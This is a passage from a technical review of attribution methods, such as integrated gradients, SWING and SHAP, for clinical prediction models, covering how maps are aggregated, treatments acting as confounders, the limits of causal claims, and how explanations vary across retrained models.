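At a gap of 24 hours, roughly the time between two morning ward rounds, ordinary integrated gradients and TIMING were both better than SWING at finding the most important cells, but SWING was still much better at identifying cells that don't matter. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off at this gap when they removed parts of SWING. Using one starting window per prediction improved the result for the top cells from 41.1 to 55.0, but it worsened the result for the bottom cells from 60.3 to 71.0, and the attributions no longer added up to the change in the prediction.

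The test probably favours SWING. Kim and colleagues replaced each removed value with the last earlier one, after a separate comparison of possible substitutes, and SWING's reference is also the value from an hour earlier. If the woman's pressure has been 62 for several hours, a zero reference gives those readings positive attributions, but removing one replaces it with another 62 and leaves the prediction unchanged. SWING gives unchanged readings little or no attribution, so its ranking matches the test. Clinicians may well prefer to see only what has changed, but part of SWING's advantage comes from defining a missing value the same way the test does.

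Temporal integrated gradients was not among the 14 comparison methods, so these results cannot show whether a reference from one hour ago works better than one from the doctor's last visit. The two methods also suit different situations, since SWING accounts for the whole change in the score, including changes due to older results and new tests, while the 2019 method isolates the values that are new to the doctor.

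To check whether the attributions make clinical sense, Kim and colleagues show maps for four patients. A sharp fall in systolic blood pressure and a fall in blood pH raised the predicted risk, and a rise in oxygen saturation lowered it. These directions agree with medical knowledge, but four chosen examples are weak evidence of how often the maps look this reasonable.

Rajkumar and colleagues independently compared SWING with four other methods on 50 changes in the score of a model that detects temperature faults in a simulated data centre. When they removed the top-ranked inputs, the results did not support the claim that SWING is better than the others. They used their own version of the code and did not confirm that it gives the same numbers as the original, so the result does not refute the claim but is a reason to test it further on hospital data.

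Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation, which is fast enough for a score that changes every hour, though integrated gradients took only 0.08 seconds. *DeltaSHAP*, an earlier method for explaining changes between consecutive predictions, estimates Shapley values using only the variables that staff measured. It took 33% less time than competing methods on the same task, predicting death.

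For scores that change every few minutes, developers can also compute fewer maps. Rajkumar and colleagues compute a new one only when the score departs unusually far from its recent average, when the inputs drift, or when the last map is too old. In their simulated temperature data, they computed a new map at about 8% of steps. At the other steps, the screen shows the previous map, labeled as belonging to an earlier change. A hospital that copied this design would need the same label, because a map from 20 minutes ago explains the change that happened then, even if the patient's risk has since moved in the opposite direction.

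## What the attributions show about vital signs and laboratory values

An attribution map explains one prediction for one patient. To find out what a model relies on in general, researchers combine thousands of maps into a ranking of variables, and most clinical papers that use integrated gradients publish such a ranking. The rule for combining the maps can change which variable ranks first.

### From single maps to a ranking

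Suppose a patient's heart rate has attributions of +0.10, −0.08 and +0.01 over three hours, and her lactate has +0.06, +0.05 and +0.04. The signed values add up to 0.03 for heart rate and 0.15 for lactate, so lactate ranks first. The absolute values add up to 0.19 for heart rate and 0.15 for lactate, so heart rate ranks first.

Because of completeness, the signed sums show how far the two variables together moved the prediction, which is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The absolute sums add up to 0.34, which is not the change in any prediction. Most researchers still use absolute values, and Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*. Their models use the vital signs of critically ill children during transfers between hospitals. A vital sign that raises the prediction at one moment and lowers it at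 another could have a signed sum near zero, although the model was using it throughout.

Sometimes, though, positive and negative attributions should cancel. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for every beat per minute by which the heart rate has risen since the previous hour. If the rate goes from 112 to 118 and the reference is 85 at both hours, the current value gets +0.33 and the previous one −0.27. The signed sum, 0.06, is the effect of the six-beat rise. The absolute sum, 0.60, is ten times as large and suggests that the model responds strongly to a fast heart rate, when it responds only to the change in rate.

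The same question comes up again when researchers pool patients. Suppose a second patient's heart rate receives −0.09, +0.11 and +0.02, and her lactate, which is low, receives −0.05, −0.06 and −0.05. Three rules give three different averages for the two patients:

| Rule | Heart rate | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Signed values throughout | +0.035 | −0.005 |
| Signed sum for each patient, then absolute values | 0.035 | 0.155 |
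| Absolute values throughout | 0.205 | 0.155 |

Keeping the values signed throughout makes lactate look irrelevant, because it raised one patient's predicted risk and lowered the other's by about the same amount. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues, 2026) used the rule in the middle row, which lets effects cancel within a patient but not between patients. This rule measures how far a variable usually moves a prediction, which is probably how most readers interpret a ranking.

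Summing absolute values also lets small numerical errors build up. If each of 48 hourly cells is off by 0.001 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel in a signed sum but can add nearly 0.05 to an absolute one. Averaging over all patients hides variables that matter a great deal for only a few patients. If 10% of patients receive a drug and its attribution is 0.30 for each of them, its average is 0.03, lower than that of heart rate if heart rate has an attribution of 0.04 for every patient.

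Researchers have to decide what counts as one variable. They can rank systolic, mean and diastolic pressure separately or combine them as blood pressure. Du and colleagues, who use diagnosis, drug and test codes as inputs, point out that the asthma drug albuterol appears in their ranking under several codes. A reader should add up the attributions for those codes before comparing the drug with other inputs.

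### Six applied studies

The studies below cover different patients and outcomes. Rocheteau and colleagues predicted how much longer a patient would stay in the ICU. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (*Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model*, 2025) trained the same kind of recurrent network on two databases to predict death. Mamandipoor and colleagues predicted renal replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood of a patient whose kidneys have failed. Park, Chung and colleagues (*A deep-learning algorithm using real-time collected intraoperative vital sign signals*, 2025) used blood pressure and heart rate from each minute of an operation to predict kidney injury after major surgery other than heart surgery. Kapur and colleagues predicted deterioration in the next 15 minutes, and Du and colleagues predicted loss of asthma control over the following year.

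| Study | Outcome | Patients | Reference input | Aggregation | Inputs ranked high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocheteau and colleagues | Remaining ICU stay, predicted at hour 24 | 146,671 stays (eICU) | Mean of each variable | Absolute, averaged over time, then patients | Troponin, ventilator settings, liver tests, urea, lactate |
| Zheng and colleagues | Death in hospital, predicted at hour 12 | 58,323 stays (MIMIC-IV), 118,021 (eICU) | Zero | Mean absolute | MIMIC-IV: urea, urine output, respiratory rate, lactate, temperature. eICU: lactate, coma scale, urea, respiratory rate, urine output |
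| Zheng and colleagues | Death within 24 hours, updated during the stay | The same | Zero | Mean absolute | MIMIC-IV: oxygen saturation, systolic pressure, lactate, diastolic pressure. eICU: coma scale, systolic pressure, lactate, base excess, urine output |
| Kapur and colleagues | Respiratory or cardiovascular deterioration within 15 minutes | 1,519 transfers of children | Not stated | Absolute | Blood pressure, exhaled carbon dioxide, earlier episodes of deterioration |
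| Mamandipoor and colleagues | Renal replacement therapy after hour 12 | 62,804 stays (MIMIC-IV) | Zero | Signed sum over 12 hours, then mean absolute | Anion gap, creatinine, ionised calcium, haemoglobin, chloride, bicarbonate, base excess |
| Park and colleagues | Kidney injury within 7 days of surgery | 110,696 patients in three hospitals | Not stated | Absolute, with the vital signs as one group | Vital signs during surgery, ahead of all preoperative variables |
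| Du and colleagues | Loss of asthma control within a year | 27,826 patients | Zero embedding | Score that gives rare codes less weight | Asthma severity codes, inhalers and other asthma drugs |

Lactate is near the top of all four of Zheng and colleagues' rankings and also appears in the ranking for length of stay. Urea, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, ranks high for length of stay and for death in hospital in both databases. Blood pressure stands out when the outcome is close in time, as in the 24-hour and 15-minute predictions. A clinician would expect all three. But a ranking can only include variables that the researchers gave the model. Kapur and colleagues gave their networks no laboratory results, so the absence of lactate from their ranking is not evidence that lactate is unimportant.

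Zheng and colleagues give the cleanest comparison between outcomes because they use the same patients and network design for each. In MIMIC-IV, urea and urine output had the highest attributions for predicting death in hospital from the first 12 hours, while oxygen saturation and systolic pressure had the highest for predicting death within the next 24 hours. Urea changes over days and partly reflects age and long-standing disease, whereas oxygen and pressure can collapse in the last hours of life. The 24-hour model also learns from those last hours, when staff had probably withdrawn life support from some patients, so the fall in oxygen may reflect doctors' earlier decision to stop treatment.

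Gap filling may also have distorted the 24-hour rankings. Zheng and colleagues interpolated linearly between measurements, and unless they redid this for each prediction using only the measurements available by then, lactate's attribution could reflect results from after the prediction was made.

They describe the rankings from the two databases as consistent. For death in hospital, four of the five variables they name for each database are the same, but for death within 24 hours, only systolic pressure and lactate are among the leading variables in both. Similar rankings don't mean that the models use the variables in the same way. The network trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.871 on eICU but only 0.761 on MIMIC-IV, where the network trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.888. Lactate can rank near the top for two models that differ in the level at which it starts to affect the prediction or in how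 much a normal result lowers the predicted risk, and a ranking of absolute values can't show either difference.

The ranking also can't show whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction, which matters most for length of stay. Rocheteau and colleagues read their top variables as signs of organ failure: troponin for a heart attack, ventilator settings for failing lungs, and urea for failing kidneys. (They also count bilirubin as a kidney marker, although doctors normally use it to assess the liver.) This reading fits what doctors know about long stays. But the stays in their data end at either discharge or death, so a sign of severe illness can shorten the expected stay as well as lengthen it. The ranking doesn't show whether a high troponin lengthened the predicted stay or shortened it because of the risk of early death.

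### What goes into the model and what it predicts

Some variables rank high because of how the researchers built the inputs or defined the outcome. In Mamandipoor and colleagues' study, the network received hourly values for 18 laboratory variables, but lactate, for example, was measured in only 3.6% of hours. Separate decision-tree models estimated the missing values from vital signs, drugs, ventilator settings, fluid balance and older laboratory results, and a smoothing step combined these estimates with the real measurements. The AUROC was 0.951 with this method and 0.923 with the last value carried forward.

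Part of the attribution for creatinine at hour 9 may therefore belong to the urine output or drug dose from which the tree model estimated it. A developer can't use gradients to pass this attribution back to the measurements, as they could with straight-line filling, because a decision tree's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. That stage would need another method, such as SHAP. Without it, the ranking shows that the network relied on estimated creatinine, but not how much of that information came from blood tests.

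Several of the top variables also contain some of the same information. The anion gap, which ranks high in this study, is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. Suppose the reference patient has sodium 140, chloride 104 and bicarbonate 24 mmol/l, a gap of 12, and the patient being explained has 138, 100 and 12, a gap of 26. If a model adds 0.1 to the score for each unit of the gap, the gap's attribution is +1.4. If another model calculates the same score from the three components, the attributions are −0.2 for sodium, +0.4 for chloride and +1.2 for bicarbonate, which also add up to 1.4. The two models give the same score for every patient whose recorded gap matches the recorded components, but the anion gap ranks first in one model and bicarbonate in the other.

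Kapur and colleagues had no timed clinical notes of when children deteriorated, so they derived the outcome from the monitor data. A cardiovascular episode required both heart rate and blood pressure to stay outside a band around the child's own recent average for at least a minute. A respiratory episode required low oxygen saturation together with an abnormal breathing rate or exhaled carbon dioxide. They argue that the model cannot just rediscover these rules, because its inputs all come from before the period it predicts. Those inputs are the full data from the last 15 minutes, plus averages and past episodes from up to two hours before that. This rules out the most direct form of circularity, but a child whose blood pressure is already unstable is more likely to leave the band soon, so heart rate and blood pressure were bound to be useful for predicting cardiovascular episodes.

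The respiratory ranking is harder to explain, because oxygen saturation is part of every respiratory episode but still ranks below blood pressure from an arm cuff. Kapur and colleagues suggest that this is because circulation and breathing fail together. The aggregation rule, which sums absolute attributions, may also contribute. A cuff takes a reading every few minutes and the software repeats it every second until the next one, so a single unusual reading can fill hundreds of cells. A dip in oxygen may last only a few seconds, so its attributions would have to be very large to outweigh those of the cuff reading.

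Aggregation could matter even more in the surgical study. Park and colleagues compared the vital signs as a group with single preoperative variables such as age. They found that the vital signs had the greatest impact on the prediction and concluded that these signals accounted for most of the models' predictive performance. A three-hour operation has 180 values each for systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and heart rate, or 540 inputs. If their attributions alternated between +0.001 and −0.001, the signed sum would be zero and the absolute sum would be 0.54, more than most single variables could reach. Whether aggregation inflated the group's impact in this way depends on how the study combined the attributions across minutes.

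Their own performance figures don't support the conclusion. SPARK is an older risk score that uses 11 variables known before surgery. For kidney injury of any severity, it did better than the network that read only the vital signs, and the gap was widest in the two hospitals that had not supplied training data:

| Inputs | Hospital that supplied the training data | Second hospital | Third hospital |
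|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK score | 0.724 | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| Vital signs during surgery | 0.707 | 0.637 | 0.607 |
| Vital signs, age, sex and kidney function | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.728 |

In the third hospital, adding age, sex and kidney function to the vital signs raised the AUROC by 0.121. For the most severe cases, the vital signs alone matched SPARK in the second hospital (0.729 against 0.727) but not in the other two. The attribution ranking may still describe the combined network correctly, since a network can rely heavily on an input that adds little accuracy. Such reliance would concern anyone planning to use the network in a new hospital.

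Some of the attribution to the vital signs may reflect the length of the operation rather than blood pressure. Operations differ in length, so Park and colleagues filled the time after each one with a constant, −0.001, that never occurs in the real data. The point where the constant begins gives the network the length of the operation. Longer operations carry a higher risk of kidney injury, but their length can be known without monitoring vital signs, and expected duration is already one of the 11 variables in SPARK.

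### Treatments and tests as signs of illness

Hardt and colleagues give two examples of normal values that can be signs that a patient is very sick. A tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml and an oxygen level of 100% are both normal for an adult, but they can also indicate that the patient is on a ventilator. A model that learns this may raise the predicted risk because of a normal value, and a clinician who reads the attribution map without knowing the reason will think the model has made a mistake.

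Which variables get credit depends on the reference and the inputs. If a patient's tidal volume and the reference are both 500 ml, tidal volume gets an attribution of zero, and the information that the patient is on a ventilator can show up only in the attributions of the measurement indicator or other ventilator settings. Rocheteau and colleagues interpret six of their high-ranking variables as signs of mechanical ventilation, including tidal volume and tidal volume divided by ideal body weight. Their ranking fits a model that uses these settings to measure how stiff the lungs are, but it also fits one that uses them only to detect that the patient is on a ventilator.

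Drugs cause the best-known version of this problem. Vasopressors, like norepinephrine, raise the blood pressure of patients in shock. When Zheng and colleagues predicted death within 24 hours, vasopressors were among the top 20 variables in both databases. In the one patient they show in detail, who died, the norepinephrine dose and the indicator that the patient was receiving it both had high attributions during the periods of high risk. The indicator could have a nonzero attribution because the reference was zero for every input, which for an indicator means that nobody had recorded the drug. Zheng and colleagues explain that patients receive vasopressors because they are in a critical condition, so the attributions cannot guide treatment.

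A helpful drug can look dangerous, as in this invented example. Of 200 patients, 100 are severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Without the drug, 50% of the severely ill and 5% of the mildly ill would die. The drug cuts both risks by a fifth, to 40% and 4%. Doctors give it to 90 of the severely ill and 10 of the mildly ill. About 36 of the 100 treated patients die (90 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.04), compared with 9 or 10 of the 100 untreated patients (10 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.05). A model whose only input is whether a patient received the drug will correctly predict a much higher risk for treated patients, and integrated gradients will correctly attribute the increase to the drug.

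Monitoring equipment can act in the same way. Kapur and colleagues had blood pressure from an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery, for only 36% of transfers. They kept the measurement indicators so that the model could learn from the team's decision not to insert a line. Arterial pressure contributed most when the model predicted a cardiovascular episode, which they think is because less stable children are more likely to have a line. If a transport service put a line in every child, having one would no longer indicate instability, and the model would probably give too many alarms.

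Du and colleagues give a test and its result a single attribution, which makes it harder to tell from the attribution map whether the model relies on the test having been done or on its result. To separate the two, they trained another version of the model using only which tests each patient had, not the results.

| Task | With results (AUROC) | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia on a blood test | 0.910 | 0.787 |
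| Low sodium on a blood test | 0.867 | 0.698 |
| Admission to an ICU | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Loss of asthma control | 0.682 | 0.676 |

The results of laboratory tests matter a great deal for predicting other laboratory results and hardly at all for predicting asthma. A laboratory test may therefore have a high attribution in the asthma model mainly because someone ordered it. Du and colleagues note that doctors order some tests mostly for hospital patients and others at routine visits, so a test can show where the patient was treated.

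Du and colleagues offer biological explanations for many of the associations, but some of these are inconsistent. Higher blood urea and a higher kidney filtration rate were both associated with a lower predicted risk of losing asthma control, which they take as a sign that healthy kidneys go with better control. But urea rises and the filtration rate falls when kidneys fail, so the urea finding suggests the opposite. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, another lung disease, also ranks high among the predictors, although the study protocol excluded patients who had it before the prediction date. Some of these patients must have been included anyway, perhaps because of how the exclusion rule handled codes. The attributions are useful here for finding errors in the cohort.

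The same model also associated two drugs, hydroxyurea and gemcitabine, with abnormal results when predicting anaemia. Gemcitabine is a chemotherapy drug that can cause anaemia by suppressing the bone marrow, where blood cells form. Hydroxyurea can do this too, but doctors also prescribe it for sickle cell disease, which itself causes anaemia. Both drugs receive the same kind of attribution, so separating a drug's effect from the reason for prescribing it requires medical knowledge from outside the model.

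The outcome in this task, renal replacement therapy, is a treatment that doctors start largely because of laboratory results, as Mamandipoor and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why they chose to predict it. A model that ranks creatinine and bicarbonate high may therefore have learned the rules that doctors follow. They also exclude only patients whose therapy began in the first 12 hours, so people already on regular dialysis before admission could remain in the data, and a high creatinine would identify many of them immediately.

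### Low blood pressure as a sign of stability

A lower blood pressure can raise or lower a model's predicted risk, because very low and very high pressures are both dangerous. Relative to a reference of 90, a pressure of 75 could lower the risk and a pressure of 50 could raise it. Jang and colleagues interpret one pattern in TIMING's attributions as evidence that lower blood pressure is a sign of stability in intensive care. This seems to contradict most of what clinicians know about shock, and it fits poorly with the examples from SWING, where a sharp fall in systolic pressure raised the predicted risk of death. But Kapur and colleagues show a two-year-old for whom three spikes of high pressure, above 76 mmHg, each raised the predicted risk.

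A low blood pressure can also get a negative attribution because of the way a model combines related rows. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for every 1 mmHg decrease in the difference between systolic and diastolic pressure, which may narrow when the heart pumps out less blood. The reference is 120 over 70 and the patient has 90 over 60. The difference has shrunk from 50 to 30, so the score rises by 0.20, with +0.30 attributed to systolic pressure and −0.10 to diastolic pressure. Someone who looks only at the diastolic row will conclude that a lower pressure protects the patient, although the model contains no such rule. Comparing the rows, or rerunning the model with a few different pressures, would reveal the mistake.

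Treatment is another possible explanation. A patient with a blood pressure of 85 on a high dose of norepinephrine is usually sicker than one with a pressure of 70 without the drug. If the model does not receive the dose, it may learn to associate lower pressure with healthier patients. The association would be real, but it would not justify letting a patient's pressure fall.

For these reasons, clinical studies can support Jang and colleagues' reading only if they concern similar patients. Lower blood pressure protects people with chronic hypertension from strokes and heart attacks over many years, but that is little evidence about patients in shock. Intensive care trials that compare lower and higher pressure targets would be more relevant, but they test the effects of aiming for a certain pressure with drugs and fluids, while the model receives only the resulting pressure. The most relevant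 evidence would come from studies of ICU patients with the same range of pressures that account for the drugs they were receiving.

### Attribution and cause

An attribution compares two inputs to a model, so it cannot show how a different treatment would affect a patient. Du and colleagues ask readers to treat their attributions as predictive associations, and Zheng and colleagues make the same point about vasopressors. By contrast, Park and colleagues write that they used integrated gradients "to elucidate causal inference", which the method cannot do. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration*, describe a heat map of vital signs as "direct evidence for prioritizing clinical interventions". Their data came from 30 stroke patients in one hospital. The map shows which vital signs raised the model's score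 over 15 seconds, and no patient in the study received a different treatment because of it.

Treating a highly ranked variable is more likely to help if the variable contributes to the harm than if it only results from it. Lactate is mostly a consequence of poor circulation, so filtering it out of the blood would lower the lactate values the model receives but leave the infection or bleeding untreated. Blood pressure is a more plausible target. Low pressure reduces blood flow to the kidneys, and Park and colleagues suggest that alerts during surgery could prompt doctors to stabilise the pressure. But it may have dropped because the patient was bleeding, and raising it with a drug would not replace the blood. Park and colleagues rightly call for further research into whether stabilising vital signs reduces kidney injury.

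Giving the model more information doesn't turn attributions into causal effects. In the example with 200 patients, a model that also had an exact measure of how ill each patient was could learn that the drug lowers the risk. Real records describe severity only in part, so the model still attributes some of the risk from severe illness to the drug. Adding blood pressure measured after treatment can make the drug look more harmful, even if the predictions become more accurate. Norepinephrine helps mainly by raising the pressure, so a model given both the dose and the resulting pressure can attribute the improvement to the pressure, while the dose keeps its association with severe illness.

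## Comparing attributions across models trained for the same task

An attribution map describes one trained network. Another network may predict death equally well for the same patients while relying on different variables, or on the same variables at different hours. Researchers therefore sometimes compare two networks' maps for the same patient. Zhang and colleagues did this in the 2019 paper that adapted integrated gradients to hospital records. They wanted to show that their new network was both easier to interpret and more accurate than an ordinary LSTM.

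In an ordinary LSTM, every unit of the hidden state can draw on every variable at every step. With 100 variables, the network can learn accidental rules, for example that a potassium of 4.2 is dangerous if the breathing rate rose 20 minutes earlier, because this happened to fit a handful of deaths in the training data. Zhang and colleagues block such rules by multiplying the weight matrices, cell by cell, with a fixed grid of zeros and ones:

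$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \bmod p = j \bmod p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the number of variables, $i$ indexes the units of the state and $j$ indexes the inputs. With 100 variables, unit 143 receives only the value and the measurement indicator of variable 43, plus the previous states of units 43, 143, 243 and so on. The network behaves like 100 small LSTMs, one per variable. A final layer combines their results only after the last time step, to produce the prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this network a feature-grouped LSTM (FG-LSTM). At the sizes they chose after tuning, it had about 193,000 recurrent weights, compared with about 629,000 for the ordinary LSTM.

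Each network was trained five times on data from MIMIC-III, which had 46,120 admissions, and its AUROC was averaged over the five runs. In GRU-D, Che and colleagues' network, filled-in values drift towards the average.

| Task | LSTM with interpolated values | GRU-D | FG-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.8564 | 0.8544 | 0.8665 |
| Death in hospital, MetaVision patients only | 0.8373 | 0.8484 | 0.8591 |
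| Acute kidney injury | 0.7433 | 0.7474 | 0.7689 |
| 20 groups of diagnoses | 0.8492 | 0.8489 | 0.8488 |

The FG-LSTM did better on death and kidney injury but no better on diagnoses. Its lead on kidney injury depended on the inputs, and the AUROC fell to 0.7489 when Zhang and colleagues added the time since each measurement as an input. The gains are larger than the variation between training runs. But all runs used the same test set of 4,733 admissions with 419 deaths, so the significance tests don't account for how the gap might differ with other patients.

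### One patient, two maps

The evidence on interpretability is a figure that compares attributions from the FG-LSTM and the ordinary LSTM for one patient. The patient had a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, throughout the 48 hours. Sodium and blood pH kept rising, which clinicians regard as deterioration, while urea stayed constant, which suggests stable kidneys. Both networks' attributions pointed in the direction clinicians would expect. The FG-LSTM's attributions changed gradually, but the ordinary LSTM's jumped at times when the values had hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues think the ordinary LSTM reacts too strongly to combinations of values over short periods, and they conclude that the FG-LSTM's attributions are "more interpretable".

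The figure covers one patient, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It also exaggerates the contrast, because Zhang and colleagues chose the four of the 100 variables whose attributions differed most between the two networks. Even two training runs of the same network would probably look different on variables chosen this way.

The bars in the figure are also on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 0.0002 to 0.002 adds as much height as a rise from 0.02 to 0.2. A jump that looks large may therefore have had almost no effect on the predicted risk.

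### Smooth maps and jumpy models

The FG-LSTM's design itself favours smooth maps. Because each variable has its own part of the state, $h^{(i)}$, the gradient for variable $i$ at time $t$ has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,t}}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T^{(i)}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T^{(i)}}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

The left factor is the same for every hour of a given variable. The right factor depends only on that variable's own history, so a sudden change in heart rate at hour 30 cannot make the attribution of urea jump then. If urea is constant, its attribution can change abruptly only when its measurement indicator switches on or off. In an ordinary LSTM, the gates depend on all variables, so a change in heart rate can alter how much of the urea value the network keeps.

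A jump of this kind can correctly describe the model. Suppose a model's score is the sum over four hours of 0.1 × urea × heart rate, both standardised. Urea is 2 throughout, and heart rate is 0, 0, 1.5 and 0. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients splits each product equally, so urea gets 0, 0, 0.15 and 0. Its attribution jumps at the third hour, although its value is constant, because urea affects the score only in that hour, so a smoother map would be wrong. Yadav and Subbian also favour smoothness when they expect maps five minutes apart to look alike, but that is an expectation about patients, and a network may not meet it.

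Zhang and colleagues still had good reason to compare the networks' attributions. A clinician has reason to distrust a network whose use of a constant urea value swings with every small change elsewhere in the record, and an attribution map is a practical way to discover this. The diagnosis also fits their accuracy results, since a network that cannot learn short-lived combinations did better on patients it had not seen. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) supports this use of explanations. It argues that explanations should bring out the differences within a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions, so that developers can choose on grounds other than accuracy. On this reading, the figure is evidence of a possible defect in the ordinary LSTM, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients explains the FG-LSTM more faithfully.

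Zhang and colleagues suspect that the same defect makes the predicted risk change abruptly as new measurements arrive. They did not measure this, and their networks predict only at hour 48, so a fair test would need networks trained to predict at every hour. A simpler test would alter the record slightly and measure how much the predictions and maps change. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) uses such a test on models that predict the remaining life of engines from sensor readings. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the standardised inputs, recomputes the map and correlates it with the original.

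In a study of children's transfers between hospitals, Kapur and colleagues compared the size of the attributions with vital signs recorded every second, to see whether spikes in attribution coincided with real changes in the child's condition. The same comparison could be used to examine the jumps in the two networks' attributions. It should cover all variables at once, because a jump in urea's attribution while the heart rate rises may come from an interaction the network has learned. A jump while nothing in the record changes needs another explanation.

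### Retrained copies of the same network

Training starts from random weights and takes the patients in random order, so training the same model twice gives two different networks. A developer therefore needs to know how much two attribution maps differ by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues had five copies of each network but show a map from only one. Maps from the other four could have revealed whether the jumps appear in every copy of the ordinary LSTM or only in that one.

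Attribution maps differ between copies of a model partly because the copies make different predictions. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed can substantially change a patient's predicted risk, and even the recommended treatment, while overall performance stays about the same. Because of completeness, the maps must then differ too. If one copy gives the woman with pneumonia a risk of 0.41 and another gives 0.30, and both give the median patient 0.08, the attributions add up to 0.33 for the first copy and 0.22 for the second.

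Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, measured how retraining a model on health records changes its explanations. One of their tasks was predicting death from MIMIC-IV with an LSTM. They trained ten copies with different random seeds and ten with different orders of the training data, and explained them with SHAP. For each pair of copies, they trained a classifier to tell which copy an explanation came from. If the classifier is right with probability $M$, the separability of the two copies is $2\,|M-0.5|$, which is 0 when it can only guess and 1 when it is always right. Their consistency score is high when separability is low. The consistency score was 0.024 for the MIMIC-IV network and 0.585 for a network that classifies diabetes patients.

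The score is strict. If one copy always gave lactate an attribution of 0.30 and another always gave it 0.31, a classifier could tell them apart perfectly, but a clinician would see the same map. The MIMIC-IV copies also varied in performance, averaging 76.4% across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while the best published model reached 84.7%. The score of 0.024 shows that the copies' explanations differ systematically, but it doesn't measure whether a clinician would notice.

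Watson and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistency. They trained groups of ten networks, adding a penalty when a classifier could identify which network an explanation came from, and averaged the networks' predictions. The consistency score rose from 0.024 to 0.101 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.585 to 0.937 on the diabetes task, but accuracy on the diabetes task fell from 83.1% to 72.3%. Networks that give every patient the same answer are also consistent, because their attribution maps are all empty, and Watson and colleagues warn that this training method can drift toward that useless result.

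Other measurements are more reassuring. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked genes by their attributions in networks trained with different seeds. With ordinary integrated gradients and one of two maps of gene interactions, a gene's percentile rank typically varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, varied more, from 0.12 to 0.16. Even a standard deviation of 0.1 means that a variable can easily move ten places in a ranking of 100, enough to drop out of a published top ten. In intensive care data, Yeo and colleagues identified recurring patterns, which they call concepts, in the internal activity of their prediction models. After they retrained their full pipeline, matching concepts shared 77% of their variables.

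Agreement between attributions also depends on the source of randomness in training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 copies of a network for each condition, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared attributions between pairs of copies that predicted the same class for the same input, using integrated gradients and three other methods. On tabular data, different starting weights generally gave the lowest agreement about the most important inputs. On images, the three sources differed less. None of the datasets was clinical. They also caution that low agreement does not prove that two networks use different mechanisms.

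Some clinical papers repeat the explanation with different random seeds without retraining the model. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* repeated its explanations with five seeds and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Its method, GradientSHAP, samples reference patients at random, and the seeds changed only that sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) recommends varying the training seed and the explanation seed separately, so that readers can see how much each contributes to differences in the attributions. Integrated gradients with a fixed reference is deterministic, so any difference between retrained copies of a model comes from training.

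### Other kinds of model

Networks with different architectures, or models that are not networks at all, can differ more than retrained copies do. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP explanations on 24 datasets, some of them from healthcare. The comparison covered only cases where the models gave the same yes-or-no answer. It used the rank correlation between two explanations, which is 1 if they put the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the main experiment, with 93,510 comparisons among four tree-based models and a logistic regression, 35.4% of the correlations were below 0.5. Where one model was tree-based and the other linear, the share was 55.6%. A smaller experiment added neural networks:

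| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement. The evidence is good for linear and tree-based models but weak for neural networks, which agreed with each other hardly more than they agreed with linear models. Another experiment found identical explanations for two XGBoost models with different seeds, but this doesn't rule out training noise. XGBoost, which builds decision trees, makes no random choices with its default settings, so the two models were the same.

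Two models can also give the same yes-or-no answer while predicting very different risks. When 9% of patients die, predicted risks of 0.02 and 0.40 for the same patient both count as "no" at a threshold of 0.5. Comparing explanations only where the predicted risks are close would separate differences in the explanations from differences in predicted risk.

In *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models*, Stenwig, Salvo Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained 20,000 XGBoost models to predict death in hospital for 73,210 intensive care patients in eICU. Each model used ten of the same 20 variables, and the models were paired so that the two in each pair shared no variables. The AUROC averaged 0.811 with a standard deviation of only 0.008, and in most pairs both models scored between 0.80 and 0.83. Among the 100 best and 100 worst models, creatinine's share of the total importance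 ranged from 6% to 23%, while age ranged only from 10% to 17%.

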